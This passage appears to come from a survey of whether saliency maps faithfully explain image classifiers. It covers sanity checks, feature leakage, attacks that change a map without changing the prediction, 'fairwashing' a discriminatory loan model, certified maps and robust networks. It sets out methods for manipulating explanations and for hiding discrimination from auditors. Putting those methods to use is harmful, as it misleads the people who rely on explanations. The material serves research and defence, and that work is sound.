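| Penalty that worsens the match | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty that improves the match | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The last two networks also had the clearest gradient maps, and the second had the noisiest. This fits the prediction, but the gradient penalty did best without modelling the data, so smoothness could be the real cause. Srinivas and Fleuret also blanked out the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy the ordinary network lost. It lost less with maps from the last two networks than with its own. This is odd if a map is meant to explain one particular network, and it suggests that maps score well on this test for finding the object.

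Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible. One alternative is to explain why a network prefers one class to another by using the difference between their logits, which cancels the shared function. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does this for class-activation maps. Another alternative is to use the probabilities instead of the logits. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented such a method and also got good results with vision transformers.

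But probability and loss gradients are nearly zero when the network is confident, so small disturbances can dominate them. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change each gradient entry by εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss barely moves while a gradient entry changes by up to 10. (Attackers can also manipulate the map through the image instead of the network, without changing the label, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes.)

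### Randomising the weights and the labels

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learning is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fitted over 95% of the training images, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

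Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights in any layer were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird from an Inception v3 network, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when the rank correlation with the original map was computed on signed values, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Displaying only absolute values, as is common, hides that change.

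Multiplying by the input is part of the explanation. An MNIST digit has a background of zeros, so multiplying it by any gradient, even a random one, gives a picture of the digit. Convolution also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The value at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient map outlines edges even when the filter is random. Edge detectors, which involve no trained network, produced pictures that closely resembled some saliency maps.

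*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result of the weight test depends on the images. If each picture contains one object in the middle, maps from a trained network and a random one may both outline it, so their similarity doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the test on these pictures.

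Later researchers have been more cautious about the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used it on a VGG16 network only as a complementary diagnostic, citing known shortcomings of randomising from the top down. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a newer version that averages its results over noisy inputs for stability.

The check is also easy to pass, and Sarpong and Commey describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its output would change completely with the weights. Gradient maps pass, which shows that they depend on what the network learned, but not that their brightest pixels are the ones that mattered.

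### Do the brightest pixels carry the most information?

Researchers often test a saliency map by deleting pixels and measuring how the network's output changes. But an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the results also depend on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the evaluator tracks the predicted or the correct class.

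Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar holes by training new networks on the altered pictures. Their measure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of its logit gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
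3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result means that bright pixels are more informative than dim ones, and random rankings give zero on average. Results for ordinary networks varied widely. They were positive for a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, but mostly no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, they were negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels ranked least important were more useful for classification than those ranked most important.

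Adversarially trained networks had generally positive results, and larger training budgets raised them further. Shah and colleagues found the same patterns with loss gradients, so an arbitrary function added to the logits can't explain them. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adversarially trained networks also have sparser maps.

The negative results don't prove that the maps are wrong about what the original networks used, because DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. A non-robust pattern spread over thousands of pixels may be useless once most of them are blank, even if the original network relied on it. The positions of the blank pixels can also reveal the object's outline, which gives the new network information unrelated to the colours.

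### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each picture contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, placed at random above or below a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the patch, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

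Shah and colleagues suspected that a map also marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they called feature leakage. When they put the digit in the top block of every image, the maps of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and not the patch, as this explanation predicts.

They then proved that leakage can occur in a simpler problem, where each input consists of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains a signal that gives the label, and all the others contain slight noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a widest-margin solution whose loss gradient has the same length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The map therefore excludes the blocks that never contain a signal, but it doesn't show which of the others contains the signal in a given input.

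Suppose each input has ten values, where one of the first five is +1 or −1 and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five values classifies every input correctly. At the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …), the gradient of this sum is 1 in all five places. This accurately describes sensitivity, because raising any of the five values by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.1. It misleads only a reader who takes it to show which value produced the prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input would single out the first value here, but it would not reliably remove the patch from BlockMNIST maps, because the pixels that form the patch's lines are not zero.

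The same sensitivity makes the sum easy to attack. Lowering all five values by slightly more than 0.2 changes the prediction, even though four of them contain no signal. Frei and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on clustered data. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units gave all five values equal weight, while one trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.35 highlighted only the value with the signal. So in this problem, noise in the map and vulnerability to attack have the same cause. Nobody has shown how much of the noise in saliency maps of photographs comes from leakage.

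### A watermark test from 2026

Practitioners often use attribution maps to check whether a network has learned a shortcut. In a well-known case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often on pictures of horses than of cars. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such maps show what the network has learned or just that the watermark is easy to see.

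They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the class. In the third, it never appeared. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. The probability that they rated a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat was 0.92 on test images with the same 80/20 split, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both.

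The maps barely reflected this difference. Adding a watermark to a test image raised the average importance of the pixels it covered from about 1 to about 2 times the image average, whichever version the network had trained on. Across the five methods tested, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between the first two groups of networks.

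High importance for a watermark may be correct in the networks that had never seen one, since an unfamiliar mark can disturb a prediction. When most dogs and few cats had watermarks, these networks' score fell from 0.90 to 0.85. But if the maps reflected what a network had learned, the first group's maps should have stood out. They should also have highlighted the empty corner of images without a watermark, because a missing watermark suggested a cat. That corner got only about average importance.

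Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low. The inverted pictures contain the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. But in the first two groups of networks, the watermark now lowered the importance that integrated gradients assigned to the area it covered. This is probably because integrated gradients, with the usual baseline of zero, multiply the average gradient by the pixel's value, and the inversion had turned the bright watermark's high values into low ones.

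The five methods did not include the plain gradient map, which has no such multiplication, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. Two of the five, deconvolution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, still gave the watermark more importance after the inversion, much as an edge detector would.

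## Can a saliency map be changed without changing the prediction?

An attacker can also change a network's saliency map with an imperceptible perturbation that leaves the prediction unchanged. This matters when people act on the map itself, as a doctor might when choosing where to take a biopsy. Researchers have changed maps by perturbing the image and by altering the network. They disagree about whether the results show a fault in the maps or in the networks.

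### Attacks that keep the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, framed the attack as a search for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) )  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε  and an unchanged prediction

Here I(x) is the saliency map, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, and D measures how much two maps differ. One attack lowered the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated importance in a region the attacker chose. Each attack took 300 small steps along the sign of D's gradient. The map doesn't change within a linear region of a ReLU network, so D's gradient is zero there. The steps were therefore computed on a smoothed copy of the network, and the results were tested on the original.

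"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on saliency maps for 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. The maps came from simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's output with its output on a reference image. One attack, which changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it without changing the predicted label. Integrated gradients resisted best, perhaps because they average the gradient over a long path, but the attacks worked on all three methods.

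Even random noise is enough to make a map's exact ranking of pixels unreliable. When each value moved up or down by 8 at random, the maps before and after shared less than 30% of their 1,000 brightest pixels on average. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 picture would share about 2%, so part of the ranking survived. The measure is also strict, since a bright spot that moves by one pixel counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Moving the map to a different object generally takes a deliberate attack.

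### Why curvature makes maps fragile

A small step δ changes the gradient of a score by about Hδ, where H is the score's Hessian. For a linear score w·x, H is zero, so an attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁ but can't change the gradient map.

Ghorbani and colleagues then considered a score g(w·x), where g is a nonlinear function such as the logistic curve. Its gradient is g′(w·x)w, and the step ε·sign(w) changes each entry of the map by a relative amount of about

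ε‖w‖₁ · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If w has length 1 and all its weights are equal, ‖w‖₁ is the square root of the number of input values. For ε = 8/255, the factor ε‖w‖₁ is about 1.7 with 3,072 input values and 12 with 150,528. For a logistic curve, g″/g′ lies between −1 and 1, so the estimated change can be larger than the map. The approximation is inaccurate for changes that large, but it shows that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the map, much as they can in the prediction.

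However, we can't use this model to explain why a map's pattern changes, because the step multiplies every entry by the same factor. The map becomes brighter or dimmer but stays proportional to w. Scaling the entries to add up to 1, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their experiments, would remove the difference in brightness. An attacker can change the pattern only if the network combines at least two different patterns of weights.

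The score max(x₁, x₂) shows how a saliency map can change while the score stays the same. At the input (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map marks only the first value. At (0.50, 0.51), the score is still 0.51, but the map marks only the second. With the score 100x₁, changing x₁ by 0.01 shifts the score by 1, but the map is the same at every input. A small input change can alter the prediction where the score has a steep slope, and it can alter the map where the score has high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly. Ordinary deep networks tend to have both steep slopes and high curvature.

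Ghorbani and colleagues also used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to compare the direction that most changes the map with the direction that most changes the score. They concluded that the two directions can be perpendicular. This is only weak evidence that fragile maps and fragile scores have separate causes, because almost any two directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are nearly perpendicular. But it does help explain why an attacker can change the map with little effect on the score.

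### Imposing a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can make the map match almost any picture. They searched for an image x′ close to the original x that minimises

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where h is the map, f is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. In one example, the map of the altered picture spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a picture of a dog produced the map of a cat.

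"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" describes an attack that slightly alters an image so that its saliency map matches a chosen target map. The paper tested the attack on six saliency methods, using 100 images per method and VGG-16, an ImageNet network. The methods included gradient maps, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among each neuron's inputs. The maps closely matched their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

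Dombrowski and colleagues explained this with the surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so an attacker who moves along it keeps the output fixed while the gradient turns. If h is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two points p and q on the surface

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q)

where λ_max is the surface's largest curvature nearby and d(p, q) is the distance along the surface. On a circle of radius 10, moving 0.05 along the edge turns the perpendicular direction by 0.3°. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same move turns it by 29°. Because the bound uses a scaled gradient, it applies to the map's pattern and not just its brightness. It is only an upper limit, though, so high curvature allows large changes without guaranteeing them.

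A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so the curvature has no upper limit where a unit switches on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the map on a copy of the network in which each ReLU is replaced by the smooth function

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β rounds the corner more, and they proved that the largest possible curvature shrinks in proportion to β. Values around 1 worked well in practice. Smoothing largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and smoothed maps were much harder to manipulate even when the attacker targeted them directly. For a single ReLU unit, the method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution. On deeper networks the two methods gave similar-looking maps, but softplus needed one pass through the network instead of the 10 to 50 typical for SmoothGrad.

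Later attacks need less access or target newer models. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a one-step attack that changes the maps of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer without access to their weights. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes a way to manipulate CLIP's explanation maps without changing its predictions.

### Altering the network

The owner of a network can change its maps without touching any image. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by

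0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), exposes the discrimination. Suppose the bank adds the tax that each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is then zero for everybody, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any decision. The gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now looks negligible beside income and tax.

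The same trick works whenever the data lie on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space. Anders and colleagues proved that if inputs have D values but lie on a d-dimensional manifold, then for any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier with the same outputs on the manifold and a saliency map close to the target. If map entries are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. This is possible because outputs on the manifold determine the gradient only along the manifold, so the gradient in the other D − d directions can be chosen freely. Real photographs lie only approximately on such a manifold.

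The theorem doesn't show that a particular network can learn such a function, so Anders and colleagues tested whether networks could do so on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained new networks to copy an original network's outputs while producing maps in the shape of the number 42. The manipulated maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on test images, and a single altered network changed the maps from gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret's method of adding the same function to every logit keeps the probabilities unchanged for all possible inputs. The networks trained by Anders and colleagues need to match the original only on natural inputs, which gives a dishonest owner more freedom to change the maps.

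To remedy this, Anders and colleagues remove the part of the map that points off the manifold. In the loan example, this projection gives the honest and manipulated classifiers the same map, (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), which again reveals the role of gender. For images, the projected maps were similar before and after manipulation and less noisy than ordinary ones. However, the method requires an estimate of the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues expected ImageNet to be difficult. Projection would also hide any real sensitivity to off-manifold perturbations, so a projected map may explain ordinary predictions well but miss what an adversarial attack exploits.

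Methods that don't use gradients are also vulnerable. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the input features using a formula from game theory. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), both can make a discriminatory model look fair. An auditor who can query the loan classifier can run a simpler test by switching an applicant's gender and checking whether the score changes. It changes by 1.8 in both the original and the manipulated version.

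Explanations from networks designed to be interpretable can also be manipulated. *Birds look like cars* (2025) attacked PIP-Net, which explains its predictions by pointing to learned visual patterns. In a PIP-Net model that classified skin lesions with 85% accuracy, a hidden trigger in the image changed the prediction from benign to malignant. A simple version of the attack was detectable because the explanation highlighted the trigger, but modified versions concealed the trigger.

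### Is the map wrong, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves defended the mapping methods, arguing that a gradient map can be correct both before and after the attack because it measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. If two nearly identical images have very different maps, the network responds differently to small changes in each. The score max(x₁, x₂) supports this defense, because it depends on the first value at (0.51, 0.50) and on the second at (0.50, 0.51).

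In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests of saliency map robustness measure the weakness of the network and not that of the mapping method, because a map should change if the network's answer does. In one of their examples, a network misclassified about half of an image's noisy copies when each pixel value changed by up to 0.05, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. They propose comparing maps only between nearby images whose logits for the predicted class are also close, and they train an image generator to find such images.

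This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem. Dombrowski and colleagues' attack already keeps the outputs almost constant, and the two inputs to max(x₁, x₂) have exactly the same score. A network can reach the same score in different ways, so the correct maps for two inputs may differ even when their logits are similar.

The defence also has limited practical value. People who look at a map usually want to know why the network classified the picture as it did, not how it would respond to changes too small to see. A map that differs between indistinguishable copies of the picture may be correct for each copy and still not answer that question. The defence doesn't apply at all to the bank's classifier, whose gradient is correct but mostly concerns combinations of income and tax that never occur.

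### Training networks with steadier maps

If the instability of saliency maps comes from the network's curvature, a less curved network should have steadier maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several ways to train a less curved network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scaled each gradient map to length 1 and searched for the small perturbation that turned the map furthest with little change to the network's output. They reported the turn as a sensitivity, where 0.61 corresponds to roughly 35° and 0.10 to about 6°. The table gives their averages for a ResNet-50.

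| Training | Accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The penalty made training about four times slower, while a larger learning rate, which makes each update to the weights bigger, did not slow it. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain that large updates prevent training from settling where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. They proved, under several assumptions about the network and its training, that this also lowers its curvature with respect to the input. They trained all the networks from scratch on small datasets, so it is still unclear whether the method works at the scale of ImageNet.

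The network in the last row of the table has the steadiest maps but does no better than guessing, so stability alone is a poor goal. The same problem could affect Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy, which swaps in softplus after training to compute the map. The original network still makes the predictions, so its accuracy doesn't change, but strong smoothing could produce a map of a function that no longer classifies images properly.

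Steadier gradient maps don't always come with steadier attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of an image. A softmax makes these weights add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that the more concentrated attention can become, the more an attack can shift it. Larger learning rates allow attention to become more concentrated. With a version of softmax whose weights need not add up to 1, larger learning rates improved stability, but the effect depended strongly on the activation function.

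Ordinary adversarial training may not protect a network's maps. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two small MNIST networks and measured what share of the brightest quarter of pixels stayed in that group. The average was 58.5% for an adversarially trained network and 57.3% for a normally trained one. Training against attacks on the map itself raised the average above 80%. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) also made maps more stable by training directly for stability, though this slightly reduced accuracy. But such training doesn't guarantee that the network uses the right features, as *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out.

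### Smoothed and certified maps

None of these defences rules out a stronger attack, but a certificate does, by proving that no perturbation up to a given size can change some property of the map. Levine and colleagues obtained one by modifying SmoothGrad. Their method makes many noisy copies of the image, marks the brightest pixels in each copy's map with 1 and the rest with 0, and averages the results. Each pixel's value is then the share of copies in which it was among the brightest.

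A short perturbation can't change these shares much, because the noisy copies of the original and perturbed images largely overlap. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most ρ. A pixel with share a is certain to stay ahead of a pixel with share b if

Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ b

where Φ(t) is again the share of a standard bell curve below t. With σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel that is among the brightest in 90% of copies will stay ahead of any pixel with a share of 81% or less. Applying the rule to the whole ranking gives a minimum overlap between the brightest pixels before and after any such attack.

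The shares are estimates from a limited number of copies, so they carry sampling error. With the usual 50 copies of an ImageNet picture, the allowance for that error is so large that two pixels' shares must differ by at least 0.79. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies. Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad gave no useful guarantee, but their modified version gave one for perturbations of length 0.03.

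*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels of a saliency map. The method labels a pixel important if it ranks in the top K% in more than 75% of noisy copies of the image, unimportant if it falls outside the top K% that often, and uncertain otherwise. With noise of σ = 0.15, the first two labels hold for all perturbations up to a length of 0.10. This is close to the length of 0.15 that Shamir and colleagues needed to fool an ordinary ImageNet network. However, the attacks at the start of this section allow changes of 8/255 per value, which can add up to a length of about 12.

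Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. On a ResNet-18, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost no certified pixels when computed at the input. LRP did much better, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did best. LRP and RISE also did well at finding the right picture in a grid of four and at identifying pixels whose removal lowered the network's confidence.

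Maps with more certified pixels weren't always better. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps computed at the network's last spatial layer had many certified pixels, but they showed nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image and did no better than chance at locating the right picture. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows a similar trade-off as smoothing increases. On MNIST, SmoothGrad maps became steadily more stable with more noise, but their predictions of how the network's output would respond to changes in the image improved only up to a point and then got worse.

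A certificate for a smoothed map also doesn't cover the unsmoothed one, which an attacker may still be able to change freely. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, raise the same problem for guarantees that a prediction will stay the same when a few more parts of an image are revealed. They treat an explanation as a set of image parts that produces the prediction when everything else is hidden. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the parts chosen by LIME, but changed its answer to "coral reef" when three more were revealed. Earlier guarantees of this kind applied to a smoothed classifier, which was often less accurate than the original.

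Jin and colleagues instead test the original classifier on random additions and estimate how often its prediction stays the same. About 150 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. Even if the rate is 99%, an attacker could still choose one of the rare additions that change the prediction.

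## Are the saliency maps of robust networks more trustworthy?

The gradient maps of ordinary networks look noisy, but those of adversarially trained networks often show the outline of the object. Tsipras and colleagues noticed this in 2018 and called it an unexpected benefit of robustness. Researchers now call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Three later theories explain why these maps resemble the image, why they follow natural variation, and why they are sparse. None of this guarantees that a clearer map is more faithful.

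### Gradients that people recognise

Tsipras and colleagues suggested a simple reason. A network with a low loss under every allowed perturbation must largely ignore those perturbations. People ignore them too, so the network and people should respond to more of the same things. But a network can ignore the same tiny changes as people do and still classify pictures by different criteria. Reznik and colleagues, for example, found robust networks whose categories differ greatly from ours.

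Methods other than adversarial training can also produce perceptually aligned gradients. If we follow the gradient to change a picture step by step and raise the score of some class, an ordinary network usually produces a grainy version of the original, while an adversarially trained one produces something that resembles the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the image. According to *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), adversarial training with small perturbations is enough to produce aligned gradients, even though the resulting networks are only slightly robust and about as accurate as ordinary ones.

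Training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people can also make them more robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack et al. (2020) trained networks to have small gradients that matched the saliency maps of a robust network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this made them more robust than a penalty on gradient size did. The new networks may have only imitated the robust one. Noack et al. argue against this because SmoothGrad maps worked better as targets than raw gradients, but a smoothed map could be a better summary of the robust network's behaviour. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) also trained networks directly for perceptually aligned gradients, and found that better alignment brought more robustness.

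### Distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from a linear classifier that predicts the class from the sign of w·x. A perturbation e changes the prediction only if w·e has the opposite sign to w·x and is larger in size. For a given length, e has the most effect when it is parallel to w, and then |w·e| = ‖e‖‖w‖. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore

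ρ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between the image and w. Since w is also the gradient map, the boundary can be far from an image only if the map resembles the image or its negative. Take the image (3, 4). With weights (1, 0), the boundary is 3 away. With weights (3, 4), it is 5 away, which is the maximum, and the map is a copy of the image.

Etmann and colleagues call |w·x|/‖w‖ the alignment. They extended the result to ReLU networks without bias terms, in which doubling the pixel values doubles every logit. Bias terms weaken the link. Let g be the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and that of its closest rival, and let ρ̃ be the distance to the boundary estimated from logits and gradients at the image. Then

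ρ̃(x) ≤ |x·g|/‖g‖ + |β|/‖g‖

where β is the part of the logit difference that comes from the biases. If β is small, a robust network must have a well-aligned map. If β is large, the network can be robust without one.

To test this, they trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned several ResNet-50s on ImageNet, with increasing penalties on the size of the loss gradient. They made 1,000 adversarial examples for each network. On both datasets the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, although on MNIST it eventually levelled off.

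For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST, but Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation on ImageNet. The dot product of an ImageNet image and its map was negative about as often as positive, so the rise in median alignment meant only that these products were more widely spread. We can't infer that the photographs farthest from the boundary have the clearest maps.

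Nonlinearity explains much of the difference between the datasets. On ImageNet, the median size of x·g grew from about 40% of the median logit difference in the least robust network to nearly 100% in the most robust one, so the penalty made the networks behave more like a linear classifier without a bias. On MNIST, this share stayed near 100% until the median distance reached about 2.4, then fell below 50%. Alignment levelled off at about the same point.

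High alignment also doesn't make a map informative. A map that copies the whole picture has perfect alignment but doesn't show which parts matter, and the sanity checks on saliency maps are good reason to distrust maps that merely look like their input. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Shifting or normalising the pixel values changes alignment, and on MNIST the black background adds nothing to the dot product, whatever the map shows there.

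### Gradients along the data manifold

The second explanation builds on the idea that ordinary networks are fragile in directions where natural images do not vary. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved that a network's gradient lies along the data manifold exactly when the network is more robust off the manifold than on it. Let f be one of the network's outputs, g its gradient at x, and Pg the part of g that points along the manifold. Add Gaussian noise u to the image, and let u_off be the part of the noise that points off the manifold. As the noise shrinks to zero,

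E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] = ‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

The left side is the share of the network's mean squared response to noise that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. The right side is the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. The two are equal because very small noise u of standard deviation σ changes the output by g·u, whose mean square is σ²‖g‖², and the off-manifold part of the noise contributes σ²‖g − Pg‖² of that. For example, if the manifold is the horizontal axis and g = (3, 1), both sides equal 1/10.

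This theorem shows little more than that a function has a small gradient in the directions it ignores. It doesn't explain why robust training should make a network ignore off-manifold directions in particular, since the usual methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the reason is how ignoring a direction affects classification. A penalty on ‖g‖² splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Training can reduce the off-manifold part without changing any prediction on natural images, but reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell the classes apart. In a linear classifier, weight decay entirely removes the weights along unused directions. These are the same leftover weights that made Melamed and colleagues' networks fragile. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues have experiments but no proof.

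A gradient along the manifold could still highlight irrelevant things, because backgrounds vary naturally too. They therefore divide each image into a signal, which contains information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of it. For a classifier that knows the true probabilities,

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The distractor contributes the same amount to ∇ log p(x | j) for every class j. Because the probabilities p(j | x) sum to 1, its contribution cancels, and the ideal classifier's map is zero on the distractor. In a test of this using MNIST digits placed next to a letter "A" unrelated to the label, an ordinary ResNet-18 tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

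Many real datasets have no such distractor. If fish usually appear in front of water, the water is evidence for "fish" and so is part of the signal. With many varied classes, the entire image may be signal, and even an ideal classifier's map wouldn't pick out the object. A map that shows only the object may therefore leave out something the network uses.

### Three degrees of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues also measured what happens as training puts more weight on robustness. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, and used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold's directions at each image. They compared the gradient maps with a diffusion model's estimate of how to make each image more typical of the data. The networks went through the same stages with all three training methods.

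| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Stronger than on-manifold | Strong | High | Noisy |
| "Bayes-aligned" robustness | Weaker than on-manifold | Little changed | High | Closest to the reference |
| Excessive robustness | Very weak | Falling | Falls steeply | Less like the reference |

Beyond a certain point, more robustness makes the maps worse, because a network that hardly responds to natural variation can't have an informative gradient. The same decline appeared on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

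These measurements don't establish that the gradients of the middle group lie mostly along the manifold. The experiment compared perturbations of equal length, and the estimated manifold had 128 dimensions, leaving 2,944 off it. If a network responds equally to small on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations, 96% of its gradient's squared length comes from off-manifold directions. For half of the squared length to lie along the manifold, on-manifold perturbations would have to change the output 4.8 times as much as off-manifold ones. The weak match that Salvatore and colleagues found between robust networks' class regions and natural directions is another reason for caution, although they didn't measure gradients at photographs.

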